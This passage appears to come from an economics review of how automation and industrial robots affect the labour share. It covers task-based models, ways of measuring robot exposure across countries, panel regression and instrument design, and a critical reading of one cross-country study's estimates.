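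In this model, the labour share can fall even when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is well below 1. The elasticity describes how firms respond to changes in wages or the cost of capital, whereas automation changes what machines can do. Automation can therefore explain a falling labour share despite the low estimates in the meta-analysis, which is its main theoretical advantage over capital deepening.

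Machines can improve without automating more tasks. If a factory replaces a steam engine with an electric motor, or a slow crane with a faster one, no worker loses a task. In the task model, such improvements have the same effect as more capital with unchanged technology. They make the tasks that machines already do cheaper, and if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, those tasks take up a smaller part of costs and the labour share rises. A country's labour share can therefore rise, fall or stay the same when it invests heavily in new equipment, depending on how much of the equipment replaces people.

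The term "displacement effect" refers to different quantities in different models. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) treats artificial intelligence as a type of capital in a production function and uses the term for the resulting loss of labour share, which depends on how easily AI substitutes for labour. In Restrepo's model, displacement is labour's loss of the tasks themselves.

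### Why pay and employment can rise while the share falls

Average pay per hour, in units of output, is the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If automation lowers the labour share from 60% to 58%, pay falls unless output per hour rises by at least 3.4%. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines, which reduces the demand for labour (the displacement effect). It also makes those tasks cheaper to do, which raises output and with it the demand for labour in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect).

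The size of the productivity effect depends on the cost saving and on how much new capital the country adds. In the simplest case, machines take over 2% of tasks and do them 30% more cheaply, which cuts total costs by roughly 0.6%. If the country adds no capital and spreads what it has over more tasks, output per hour rises by about 0.6% and average pay falls by nearly 3%.

But automation also raises the return on capital, which attracts investment. If investment continues until the return falls back to its original level, capital per hour rises by about 10%, output per hour by about 4.5% and average pay by about 1%. The labour share is 58% whether or not capital adjusts. This explains why *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) found that automation may reduce wages when capital is fixed, while Restrepo's later review shows that average wages rise in a competitive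 economy where capital is freely available.

Automation is less likely to raise pay if it cuts costs only slightly. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies "so-so" if they are just cheap enough to replace workers but add little to output. Even if average pay rises, welders who lose their tasks and cannot easily move to other work may earn less. Their losses are smaller when moving is easier, because more groups of workers then share the effect.

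Employment can also rise. Higher pay may draw more people into work. A firm that automates can also cut its prices and take customers from its rivals. If demand for its products responds strongly enough, the firm employs more people in total, even though it needs fewer for each unit of output. Its rivals may shrink, so employment growth in firms that adopt robots is a poor guide to national employment.

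New tasks counteract displacement. Past technologies also created work that people did better than machines, such as programming and maintaining the new equipment. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect and show that it always raises the labour share. In the simplest case, if machines take over 2% of tasks and new work for people replaces an equal amount of machine work, a labour share of 60% stays at 60%. The labour share's historical stability is therefore compatible with continuous automation, as long as new tasks kept pace.

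In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the long-run labour share is about 40% if no new tasks appear and about 60% if new tasks balance automation. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the assumption about new tasks, and it is not a forecast because the model's values are illustrative.

### The automation paradox

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that pay in the United States, Japan and ten European countries would rise if the labour share fell further. This is a stronger claim than that pay can rise while the labour share falls. David Autor is a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and B.N. Kausik is an independent researcher.

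Autor and Kausik start from the same formula for pay. A lower labour share cuts workers' part of each unit of output, but it also means that the economy relies more on capital, which raises output if capital is plentiful. Pay is therefore highest at some labour share between the extremes. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, this pay-maximising share depends only on capital per hour. If the actual labour share is above it, a fall in the labour share raises average pay.

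They fitted a constant-elasticity production function to American data for 1954 to 2019 and to data for the other 11 countries from 1995 to 2020 or 2021. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the others, so the conclusion does not rely on an elasticity above 1. For the United States, they estimate that each 1% fall in the labour share (0.6 of a point if the share is 60%) raises average pay by 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth over the period to the falling share. In the other countries, the share rose slightly on average, which they estimate slowed wage growth.

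The calculation has a serious weakness, the units problem that Cantore and Levine describe. With an elasticity close to 1, output per hour in Autor and Kausik's equation is approximately A × k^(1−λ), where k is capital per hour, λ is the labour share and A is total factor productivity. Autor and Kausik calculate the effect of a lower λ while holding A and k constant, so a 1% fall in λ changes pay by roughly λ × ln(k) − 1 percent.

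The logarithm of k depends on whether capital is measured in dollars or thousands of dollars. Suppose λ is 0.62 and each hour of work uses $180 of capital, which is about what the American estimate implies. The formula then gives a pay rise of about 2.2% if capital is entered as 180 dollars, but a pay cut of about 2.1% if it is entered as 0.18 thousand dollars. The effect on pay cannot depend on the units, so the formula does not identify the effect of automation. The change in λ would have to come with a matching change in A, and only evidence on how much automation saves can determine the size of that change.

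In the task model, the dollar version implies that output per hour must rise by about 3.4%, with no additional capital, for pay to rise by 2.4% when the labour share falls by 1%. At that rate, automating 2% of all tasks would raise output by more than 11%. Machines would have to do those tasks at well under 1% of the cost of using people. That may be true of some calculations and printing, but it is implausible for the typical job that a firm is about to automate.

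The general theorem holds despite this objection, and pay could still rise as the labour share falls, but the numerical estimates, including the 16%, deserve little weight. Autor and Kausik also note that their result assumes competition. If the labour share falls because firms gain market power, pay falls too, without the gain in output that automation would bring. Their results concern average pay, and they warn that a lower labour share would concentrate income among people who own capital.

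### What each mechanism predicts for a country panel

If capital deepening with unchanged technology explains changes in the labour share, the share should fall as the capital-output ratio rises when the elasticity of substitution, s, is above 1, and rise with it when s is below 1. With an elasticity near the 0.5 that Gechert and colleagues report for country data, countries that accumulate more capital should have a rising labour share. The effect should be stronger from one year to the next than over decades, because their short-run elasticities are about 0.4 lower than their long-run ones.

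Automation should lower the labour share at a given capital-output ratio, whatever the value of s. It also raises that ratio, so a regression that includes only total capital can mistake automation for capital deepening. In the example with new investment, automation raises capital's share from 40% to 42% and K/Y by 5%. Someone who assumed that technology had not changed would infer an infinite elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, although the example's production function has an elasticity of 1. A panel therefore needs a measure of automation, such as the number of robots, separate from the total capital stock. Karabarbounis notes that aggregate capital-output ratios have been stable while the labour share fell. This is hard to reconcile with capital deepening and, to a lesser extent, with automation, which is one reason he and others also look to rising profits.

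Restrepo finds that it is harder to predict whether automation raises or lowers the labour share of a country than that of a firm, because automation also changes wages throughout the economy and moves activity between firms and industries. He expects these additional effects to be small, citing an estimate that automation since 1980 raised American wages by only 6% and barely changed the mix of industries. The national share would then fall, but the firm-level theory does not determine by how much.

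New tasks are harder to allow for because no standard country dataset counts them. If countries that install more robots also create more new work for people, a panel will measure the net effect. An estimate near zero could then mean that robots displaced few workers, or that they displaced many and the new work made up for it.

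## How exposure is measured and the regression set up

No statistical office counts the tasks that machines have taken over from people, so economists who run country panels use proxies for automation. These range from counts of industrial robots to a language model's estimates of what machines could do in each country.

### Counting robots

Most cross-country studies of robots use data from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, which has published yearly figures since 1993. Robot suppliers report how many robots they delivered to each country, and national robot associations fill in gaps. In *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022) call the IFR data the only reliable source of comparable figures for many countries over a long period. They also stress that the IFR collects the data to inform its members about their market,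 and that research is a side use.

The IFR defines an industrial robot as a manipulator that runs automatically, moves along at least three axes and can switch to other jobs. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, explains that this excludes automated warehouse storage and equipment that serves only one machine, such as a dedicated loader for a machine tool. The count also excludes conveyors, knitting machines and robots that a company builds for its own use. It doesn't include software, so an insurer that replaces half its clerks with a computer system doesn't increase its country's robot count.

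The IFR cannot observe how many robots are still in use. Outside Japan, where the national association reports the stock, it adds up the robots installed over the last 12 years, assuming that each one works for exactly 12 years. Müller reports that a pilot study in 2000 suggested a service life closer to 15 years, while some of the cheap robots that recently became popular may last less than five. Economists usually assume that machines wear out gradually, and some rebuild the stock on that basis. The table shows how many of 1,000 robots installed in one year remain in the stock under each assumption.

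| Years after installation | IFR rule | 5% a year | 10% a year | 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 774 | 590 | 444 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 569 | 314 | 167 |
| 12 | 0 | 540 | 282 | 142 |

Jurkat and colleagues found that a depreciation rate of 5% comes closest to the IFR's own worldwide stock. For a single country, the IFR rule can still create a sudden drop, because a large batch of robots installed in 2000 is removed from the stock in 2012 whether or not they are still in use.

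Every robot counts as one unit, whatever its size, quality or age. Robots have probably improved since 1993, so a count that allowed for quality would have grown faster. The robot itself makes up only about a third of the cost of a working system, which also includes software and other equipment.

### Gaps in the early years and the small countries

Before 2004, the IFR had figures from national associations for nine countries and for North America as a whole. For every other country it relied on a few suppliers. Suppliers began to report consolidated data by country and industry in 2005. The number of countries with a positive robot stock rose sharply between 1998 and 2010, partly because more countries entered the records.

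If a country's robot records start late, its calculated robot stock can grow even when the true stock is constant. For example, a country might have installed 100 robots every year for decades and have a constant stock of 1,200, but have records only from 2005. Without an estimate of the robots installed before then, its calculated stock would be 100 in 2005, 200 in 2006 and 1,200 in 2016. This would enter the regression as a twelvefold increase in automation.

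The coverage of some countries' robot data also changes partway through the sample. The American series includes Canada and Mexico until 2010, and the Australian series includes New Zealand until 2004. Japan counted dedicated robots as well as multipurpose ones until 2000, and the older machines stayed in its stock for years afterwards. Country fixed effects do not remove the errors these changes create, because they only absorb errors that are constant over time.

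For data from 2014 onwards, the IFR withholds any figure that comes from fewer than four companies, to protect their sales data. It instead counts the robots under an "unspecified" industry, or adds them to the total for a group of countries and reports zero for the country itself. The rule does not apply to published stocks, so a small country can show no installations in a year when its stock rises. Researchers who rebuild the stock from installations so that they can apply gradual depreciation need to check for these false zeros.

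### Five countries and the choice of denominator

*The Impact of Robots* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) reports that China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany account for 80% of the robots installed each year. The table combines 2025 installations from the Federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* with 2024 densities from its *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas*.

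| Country | Robots installed, 2025 | Share of world installations | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 59% | 166 |
| United States | 38,500 | 6% | 307 |
| Japan | 36,200 | 6% | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 5% | 1,220 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | 4% | 449 |

A regression that measured exposure by raw robot counts would mostly compare China with all other countries. Researchers avoid this by taking the logarithm of the robot stock, so that equal percentage increases count equally, or by dividing the stock by the number of workers to get robot density.

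Robot density depends heavily on the employment figures used to calculate it. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reported in *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) that China had 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2023, the third-highest density in the world. In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, the blogger ameliakmichael divided China's stock of 1.76 million robots by this density and got a manufacturing workforce of only about 37 million. The IFR has since adopted updated Chinese labour statistics and puts the 2024 density at 166, which it says is a rise of 17%. That implies a 2023 density of about 142, less than a third of the original figure, and a workforce of about 124 million.

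Researchers therefore have to compute density themselves, using employment data from one consistent source. The ready-made series in Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* (2026) covers only 2023 and 2024. Researchers also have to choose which workers to count. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) divide by all industrial workers, including those in construction, mining and utilities, and get 8.4 robots per thousand workers in the United States and 19.7 in South Korea for 2014.

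Dividing each year's robot stock by employment in the starting year prevents later job losses from raising measured robot density. A country with 1,000 robots and 100,000 factory workers has a density of 10 robots per thousand workers. If 20,000 of those workers lose their jobs to foreign competition, density based on current employment rises to 12.5, even though the number of robots hasn't changed.

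### Imports of robots and other machines

Trade data cover many machines that the IFR leaves out. Acemoglu and Restrepo used trade data on numerically controlled machines, automatic welding machines, and weaving and knitting machines to check whether their results for robots held for other kinds of automation. Trade data also include values, so an expensive robot counts for more than a cheap one.

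Robot imports leave out the robots a country makes for itself. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that Germany and Japan each had six major robot producers, against one in the United States, so low German or Japanese imports would be a poor guide to how automated those countries are. In China, domestic manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots installed in 2025. Imports are a better measure for countries that make no robots, which include most poor ones, although resellers sometimes ship the robots on to other countries. Import data also cover only one year's purchases, so estimating the stock of robots requires adding up imports over time and choosing a depreciation rate.

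### The price of investment and capital per worker

The relative price of investment compares the price of capital goods with the price of consumer goods. It is available for far more countries and years than robot counts, but it measures the incentive to buy machines, not whether anyone bought them. It also covers buildings, whose price has little to do with automation.

Another weakness of the price of investment in a panel is that it tends to fall in most countries at the same time, because they buy much of their equipment on world markets. Year effects absorb any fall that all countries share. The remaining variation comes from things like exchange rates, tariffs and local building costs, some of which could affect the labour share directly.

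Capital per worker has similarly wide coverage, but it mixes machines that replace people with machines that help them. It also moves with the business cycle. In a recession, firms lay off workers but keep their buildings and equipment, so capital per worker jumps just as the labour share temporarily rises. Yearly data can therefore show the labour share rising with capital per worker even if neither affects the other.

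### Routine jobs and task scores

Routine exposure is the share of a country's jobs that consist of repeatable tasks, such as bookkeeping or assembly work, that computers can take over. Researchers score each occupation by how routine it is and weight the scores by the number of people in each. Like the price of investment, routine exposure measures the potential for automation, not how much has taken place. Automation removes routine jobs such as typing, so exposure measured every year would fall most in the countries that automated most. Researchers therefore usually fix it at its value in a starting year.

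Exposure measures usually give a typist in Kenya the same score as a typist in the United States, although the Kenyan employer may pay much lower wages and have fewer computers. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) tried to remove this limitation by having a language model judge 18,797 work tasks from O\*NET, the American government's database of occupations, separately for each of 124 countries. The model rates each task from 0, for no credible way to automate it, to 3, for a task that machines could largely take over. Level 1 means that technology can assist but does not noticeably reduce the human work. Garg and colleagues measure a country's exposure as the percentage of tasks at levels 2 and 3, to separate automation from assistance.

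The scores range from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income economies, 43.2% of the model's judgements changed from exposed to unexposed when they were based on local rather than American conditions, compared with 6.7% in high-income economies.

The Atlas also gives a rough idea of how much automation robot counts miss. Machines that do physical work account for only about a quarter of the exposed tasks in high-income countries and about 5% in low-income ones, where simple rule-following software makes up more than half. Scores for physical work in manufacturing rise with robot use and density across countries, which suggests that the scores have some validity. Country-specific scores also predicted how sophisticated firms' technology was better than fixed industry scores did in 11 of 12 countries that Garg and colleagues had left out when fitting the model.

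The scores are a model's judgements about what is feasible, and the tasks come from a list of American jobs. More importantly for a panel, each country has only one score, not one for each year.

### Why a fixed score drops out

A regression with country fixed effects effectively subtracts each country's average from every variable. China's score is 61.6 in every year, so subtracting its average leaves zero, and South Sudan's score also becomes zero. The regression then cannot estimate the effect of the score, and statistical software will drop the variable or report an error. The same happens to routine exposure fixed at a starting year.

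Researchers can use a score that is fixed over time by multiplying it by something that changes, such as the world price of computers. The regression then estimates whether the labour share fell further in high-score countries as computers got cheaper. This works only if nothing else made the labour share change differently in high-score and low-score countries. That is hard to ensure with the Atlas because its scores rise strongly with GDP per capita, so any difference in labour share trends between rich and poor countries could be mistaken for an effect of automation.

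Another option is to regress the change in the labour share over, say, 20 years on the score, but the score's date is a problem. The Atlas score reflects what was feasible in 2026 given each country's machinery and connections at that time, and these partly result from the investment the regression is supposed to explain.

### The standard equation

For country i in year t, the usual regression is

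labour share(i,t) = b × exposure(i,t) + c × controls(i,t) + country effect(i) + year effect(t) + error(i,t)

The equation includes a fixed effect for each country and a year effect that captures anything that affects all countries equally, such as a worldwide recession. The coefficient of interest is b. In *Diffusion of Industrial Robotics and Inclusive Growth*, Fu, Bao and colleagues estimated this equation for 74 economies from 2004 to 2016. They measured exposure as the logarithm of the robot stock and, in the labour share regression, controlled for imports, exports, the price of investment, school enrolment and patent applications.

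Suppose two countries both start with 10,000 robots and a labour share of 60%. Country A ends with 20,000 robots and a share of 58%, and country B ends with 40,000 robots and a share of 57%. The number of robots doubled once in A and twice in B, and B's labour share fell by one more percentage point. The estimated effect of each doubling is therefore a fall of 1 point. Robots account for 1 point of the fall in A and 2 points in B, and the remaining point in each country is captured by the year effect, whatever caused it.

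When exposure is the natural logarithm of the robot stock, doubling the stock raises exposure by 0.693, so the labour share changes by 0.693 × b, where b is the coefficient. If the share is in percentage points, a coefficient of −1 means that a doubling of robots goes with a fall of about 0.7 points, and a 10% increase with a fall of about 0.1 points. In the two-country example, b is −1/0.693, or about −1.44. Some papers write the labour share as a fraction such as 0.60, which turns a coefficient of −1 into −0.01.

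Measuring robots in logarithms gives a country with very few of them as much influence as a country with a million. If a country with a GDP of $100 billion goes from 10 robots to 100, a coefficient of −1 implies a fall of 2.3 points in its labour share. Workers would lose about $2.3 billion a year to 90 robots, or more than $25 million per robot, which is more than any robot's work is worth. If a regression finds such an effect in countries with few robots, something else that arrived with them, such as foreign-owned car plants, is a likelier cause. This is a reason for caution about Fu and colleagues' finding that the labour share falls with robots only in developing countries.

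The logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers either drop observations with no robots or add one to every stock. Adding one treats a country's first robot as a doubling of its stock. Using robot density instead avoids both problems, and b is then the change in the labour share for one more robot per thousand workers. But the results then depend more on the few countries with very high densities, such as South Korea.

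### Yearly data and long differences

Robots spread slowly, and the labour share jumps around from year to year. A long difference uses only the change between two distant years:

change in labour share(i) = b × change in exposure(i) + c × change in controls(i) + constant + error(i)

Taking the change between two years removes the country effect, and the constant replaces the year effects. In *Robots at Work*, Graetz (2015) sets out such an equation for 1993 to 2007, with one observation per industry in each country. Acemoglu and Restrepo use changes in robot density between 1993 and 2014.

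Long differences reduce the bias from random errors in exposure, which pull b further towards zero the larger they are relative to the true differences in growth between countries. Suppose the logarithm of the robot stock contains a random error of about 0.1 each year, and countries' true yearly growth also differs by about 0.1. A regression on year-to-year changes would then recover only about a third of the true effect. Over 14 years, if the same countries keep growing faster, the true differences reach 1.4 while the error stays the same size, so the regression recovers about 99%. Errors that build up over time, such as those from a late start to the records, do not shrink relative to the true differences in this way.

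The drawback of long differences is a much smaller sample. A panel of 74 countries over 13 years has 962 observations, and its long difference has 74. Starting in 1993 gives the longest period, but few countries have good robot data that far back. Starting in 2004 or 2005 allows many more countries and matches the first years of the ILO's labour share series, but leaves out the decade in which robots first spread through much of European industry.

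Yearly and long-run estimates can also differ for economic reasons. A firm may keep its welders for some years after it buys robots, and new tasks take time to appear. A difference between the two estimates does not by itself show that either is wrong.

### When expensive labour attracts robots

A high labour share may cause firms to buy robots. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a firm automates a task once the wage, adjusted for how much a worker produces, exceeds the cost of a machine. If a machine costs $50,000 a year and does one worker's job, a firm would replace a worker it pays $60,000 but not one it pays $45,000. A strong union or a shortage of workers can therefore raise both the labour share and the robot stock.

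This can bias b in either direction. If pay rises and firms respond by installing robots in the same year, the two rise together, and the regression understates how much robots lower the labour share. But if the labour share rises temporarily and firms install robots two years later, just as the share returns to normal, the fall will look like an effect of the robots.

Fu and colleagues checked for reverse causality by replacing the current robot stock with earlier values, since this year's labour share cannot affect last year's purchases. The check is weak because the IFR's stock is a sum of installations over 12 years, so this year's stock and last year's have 11 years of installations in common. Firms may also buy robots because they expect labour to become expensive. Lagged exposure works only if past robot purchases are unrelated to everything else that moves the labour share today,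 and a lag does not rule out a lasting influence on both, such as a growing car industry.

### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that shifts exposure and affects the labour share only through exposure. Researchers first predict exposure from the instrument, then relate the labour share only to the predicted part. They can check in the data that the instrument predicts exposure well, but they cannot fully test whether it affects the labour share in other ways.

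Robot use in other countries is a popular instrument, because a French wage dispute doesn't make Danish factories buy robots, while a fall in robot prices affects both. In a country panel, the simple average across all other countries does not work. If there are N countries and X is the total exposure of all of them in a given year, the average for the others is

(X − own exposure) / (N − 1)

Year effects absorb X because it is the same for every country. This leaves the country's own exposure multiplied by −1/(N−1), so the "instrument" is the original variable rescaled and gives the original estimate.

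To predict a country's exposure to robots, researchers take robot adoption abroad in each industry, such as cars or electronics, and weight it by the industry's share of the country's employment in a starting year. A country with a large share of its workers in the car industry in 1993 gets a high predicted exposure, whatever its own firms later did. This works only if countries with large car industries would otherwise have had the same trend in their labour share as other countries. It fails if foreign robots make foreign cars cheaper and squeeze the profits or wages of domestic carmakers.

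The industry data are also weak. Jurkat and colleagues found that, on average, 45% of a country's robot stock between 1993 and 2019 was not assigned to any industry, though the figure was 28% in Western and Northern Europe and has fallen sharply since 2005. Only eight countries, all European, have a breakdown by industry for the whole period.

In *Robots at work*, a study of 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, Graetz and Michaels (2018) built an instrument from the tasks that robots can do. They matched the tasks that robots now do with the tasks of American workers in 1980, before robots were widespread, and calculated the share of each industry's hours that went to jobs that later became replaceable. Industries with a higher share did adopt more robots. The index has one value per industry, which does not change over time, so it suits comparisons between industries. The instrument is valid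 only if replaceable industries had no other reason to change, but many of their tasks may also have been easy to move abroad.

Population ageing varies by country, so it suits a country panel better. Acemoglu and Restrepo measure it as the rise in the ratio of workers over 55 to workers aged 21 to 55. They argue that ageing makes middle-aged production workers scarce, which encourages firms to buy robots. Ageing explains about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption from 1993 to 2014. A rise of 10 percentage points in the ratio is associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3. Workers may move to or from countries that automate, which could distort these estimates, so Acemoglu and Restrepo predict ageing from past birth rates.

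Using birth rates does not rule out effects of ageing on the labour share other than through robots. An older population spends more on health care, where most income goes to pay, and that would raise the share. Suppose a 10-point rise in the ageing ratio lowers the share by 0.8 points and adds 1.6 robots, which gives an estimate of −0.5 points per robot. If ageing also raised the share by 0.4 points through health care, robots must have lowered it by 1.2 points, and the true effect is −0.75 points per robot. Ageing could also lower the share through other routes, and the estimate would then overstate the effect of robots.

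### Common trends and few countries

Without a convincing instrument, the regression relies on common trends. After allowing for the controls, the labour share in countries that adopted many robots must be assumed to have moved in parallel with the share in other countries had they not adopted them. Year effects cannot remove differences in trends between countries. Robot stocks rise in most countries almost every year, so they will be correlated with anything else that rises steadily, such as the weight of foreign-owned companies in an economy.

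One check is whether the labour share was already falling faster in countries that went on to adopt robots, but few countries have the early data for this. Another is to give each country its own linear trend. When robot use grows almost linearly, however, this removes much of the effect the researcher wants to measure, so an estimate that falls to zero is hard to interpret.

The panels also contain less information than their size suggests, because one year's labour share largely predicts the next year's. If 13 years of data for a country are equivalent to only about three independent observations, the 962 observations of a 74-country panel are equivalent to about 220. Standard errors calculated without accounting for this are about half as large as they should be, so an effect that is indistinguishable from zero can look statistically significant.

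Researchers usually cluster the standard errors by country, which allows for any pattern of correlation between the errors in different years of one country. Clustering is reliable only with many countries, and a common rule of thumb is 40 or more. With 17, clustered standard errors tend to be too small, and raising the threshold for significance from 1.96 to 2.12 standard errors, the value for 17 countries, usually does not fully correct for this. Many economists then use a bootstrap, which re-estimates the regression thousands of times, each time reversing the sign of all the errors in some randomly chosen countries, to see how often chance alone would produce so large a coefficient.

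A simpler test is to re-estimate the regression leaving out one country at a time. If b loses most of its size without South Korea or China, it reflects what happened in that country and is not evidence about the others, even with a better standard error.

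## Evidence from country panels of robot use

Few economists have tested directly whether countries with more robots saw their labour share fall further. Most work on robots compares industries, regions or firms, and most of the country-level work is about productivity. In *The contribution of robots to productivity and GDP growth in advanced economies*, Cette, Spiezia and Nobile give three examples of research on robots and the labour share, of which two use Spanish data and one is a theoretical model. Guimarães and Gil (2019), in *Explaining the labor share*, also built a model, in which automation lowers the American labour share but raises employment and wages, while labour market institutions hardly matter. Their model describes how automation could have lowered the share, but it doesn't test whether the share fell further in countries that automated more.

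### Seventy-four economies, 2004 to 2016

Fu and colleagues ran such a test on 45 "developed" economies (those the World Bank classes as high-income) and 29 "developing" ones. The developed group includes Argentina, Oman and Saudi Arabia, and the developing group includes China, Romania and Russia. They regressed the ILO's labour share, in per cent of GDP, on the logarithm of the robot stock, with country and year effects and standard errors clustered by country. They ran each regression with the current year's robot stock and again with the previous year's, because this year's labour share cannot affect last year's robot purchases.

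The table gives their estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| | All | Developed | Developing | All, robots lagged | Developed, robots lagged | Developing, robots lagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stock (log) | 0.546 (0.42) | 0.701 (0.42) | −1.882 (13.70) | −0.022 (0.46) | 0.042 (0.46) | −36.300 (10.45) |
| Imports, % of GDP | −0.088 (0.06) | −0.063 (0.07) | −0.120 (0.46) | −0.086 (0.06) | −0.057 (0.08) | 0.221 (0.30) |
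| Exports, % of GDP | −0.266 (0.06) | −0.288 (0.06) | −0.134 (0.76) | −0.299 (0.06) | −0.314 (0.06) | 0.192 (0.46) |
| Price of investment | −12.360 (4.42) | −13.826 (5.03) | −3.812 (36.84) | −16.710 (4.55) | −17.516 (5.10) | 7.907 (9.20) |
| Secondary enrolment, % | 0.097 (0.06) | 0.075 (0.06) | 0.131 (0.76) | 0.150 (0.07) | 0.145 (0.07) | −0.988 (0.51) |
| Patent applications (log) | −1.051 (0.81) | −0.666 (0.83) | −0.816 (20.33) | −0.710 (0.94) | −0.452 (0.96) | 19.652 (12.20) |
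| Observations | 220 | 196 | 23 | 191 | 169 | 19 |

Their finding that the labour share falls with robots only in developing economies rests on the −36.3 in the last column.

### The estimate for developing countries

A coefficient of −36.3 is far too large to be an effect of robots. It implies that 10% more robots lower the labour share by 3.5 percentage points and that twice as many lower it by 25 points. The share averages 41.4% in the developing group, so tripling the robot stock would leave workers with about 1.5% of GDP. Robot stocks in these countries were low and grew quickly over the period, so large percentage increases were common.

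The estimate also conflicts with the productivity results in the same paper. Fu and colleagues found that robots had no measurable effect on output per worker in developing countries, with a coefficient of 0.003 for the current stock and −0.006 for the lagged one. If output per worker doesn't change, a fall in the labour share from 41% to 16% means average pay falls by about 60% when a country doubles its robots.

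They explain the result by arguing that firms in rich countries invent most robots, so robots suit economies with plenty of capital. In their view, poorer countries therefore have to accept more capital-intensive production without the economies of scale that make robots cheap. This may be true, but it could not explain an effect of this size.

The regression estimates at least 14 coefficients from 19 observations. Six are for robots and the five controls. At least eight are for country and year effects, because with 19 observations the number of countries plus the number of years must be at least nine (four countries over five years, for example). A regression with so few observations per coefficient can fit almost any data closely, so its R-squared of 0.99 is uninformative. The other coefficients in the column are also implausible. A doubling of patent applications is associated with a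 labour share 13.6 points higher, and a 10-point rise in secondary enrolment with a share 9.9 points lower.

The robot coefficient is 3.47 times its standard error, which would be significant at the 1% level in a large sample, but Fu and colleagues report significance at only the 5% level. A ratio of 3.47 is significant at 5% but not at 1% only if the test has between three and seven degrees of freedom. When errors are clustered by country, statistical software normally sets the degrees of freedom to the number of countries minus one, so the estimate probably comes from only four to eight of the 29 developing countries.

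China, which has the most robots in the world, is missing from Fu and colleagues' labour share results for every group of countries. They repeated their regressions without China, Japan and South Korea because they worried that very fast growth in robot use could bias the estimates. The developing-country columns for the labour share were identical to the last digit, which means that China had already dropped out for lack of data.

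With the current robot stock, the developing-country coefficient is −1.882 and its standard error is 13.70, so the estimate is compatible with large effects in either direction. Using the previous year's stock instead changes the coefficient to −36.3, although the two stocks consist mostly of the same robots. The real effect of robots cannot change that much within a year, so the difference probably comes from losing four observations and from chance.

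Fu and colleagues also misinterpret coefficients on logarithms in the text, which could mislead readers about the sizes of the estimates. They interpret a coefficient of 1.186 in their employment regression as a 1.186% rise in employment for each 1% increase in robots. Because the employment rate is in percentage points and robots are in logarithms, the correct figure is about 0.012 percentage points, 100 times smaller.

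### How 630 observations became 220

Fu and colleagues have a robot stock for all 962 country-years in their panel, but the labour share for only 630 and the price of investment for only 388. A regression can only use country-years for which every variable is available. Because different country-years are missing for different variables, 220 observations remain, about a third of those with a labour share. For developing countries the number falls from 118 to 23, and to 19 when robots enter with a lag. The productivity regression, which leaves out the price of investment and the patent count, has 739 observations.

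The price of investment oddly has the fewest observations of any variable, although its source, the Penn World Table, publishes it for far more countries and years. Fu and colleagues don't explain the gaps. They include the price in every labour share regression, so their results don't show what the 410 observations without it would add.

The labour share series may leave out the income of the self-employed. Fu and colleagues don't say whether it does, and it must be a different series from the ILO's current modelled one, which has no gaps from 2004 onwards. It averages 51.2% in the developed group and 41.4% in the developing one, and a difference of that kind is typical of series that leave this income out. If this one does, the shift from self-employment to paid jobs will distort the results.

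### The estimates for high-income countries

The results for high-income countries are much more useful because they rest on 196 observations, or 169 with lagged robots. With the current stock of robots, the coefficient is 0.701, so a doubling of robots goes with a labour share about 0.5 points *higher*. This is significant only at the 10% level. Without Japan and South Korea, the coefficient is almost the same (0.699) but is no longer significant at the 10% level. With lagged robots, the effect of a doubling is 0.03 points, which is effectively zero.

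The fall from 0.5 points to zero would make sense if firms buy robots when labour is expensive, because the lag would remove part of that link. But the difference between the two estimates is not much larger than the uncertainty in each, so chance could also explain it.

Neither estimate rules out an effect of robots on the labour share. The 95% confidence interval for the lagged estimate runs from a fall of 0.6 points for each doubling of robots to a rise of nearly 0.7. On the ILO's figures, the world's labour share has fallen by roughly a point per decade, so an effect near the bottom of that interval would explain a large part of a decline of that size in a country that doubled its robots in ten years.

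Combined with the productivity results, these estimates suggest that workers' pay in high-income countries kept pace with the gains from robots. Doubling the current robot stock is associated with about 1.3% higher output per worker and a labour share 0.5 points higher. From a base of 51%, that increase in the labour share would raise average pay by roughly another 1%. With lagged robots, output per worker and pay both rise by about 0.8% to 0.9%. The comparison is rough because the two regressions use different samples. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a systematic review, places the study among six whose evidence on whether technology raises real incomes is ambiguous or indirect, because the productivity gain appears only in developed countries.

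### What the control variables show

Exports have a clearer relationship with the labour share than robots do. In high-income countries, a rise in exports equal to 10% of GDP is associated with a labour share about 3 percentage points lower, and the coefficient is nearly five times its standard error. Imports have no significant relationship with the labour share. This is surprising if cheap foreign goods replace domestic workers, though a country that moves labour-intensive production abroad may export more as well as import more.

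Oil prices could produce the same pattern. The developed group includes Kuwait, Norway, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. When the oil price rises, exports and profits both grow relative to GDP in these countries, and the labour share falls. Year effects don't remove this because the price affects oil exporters differently from other countries. How much this matters depends on how many of these countries had complete data.

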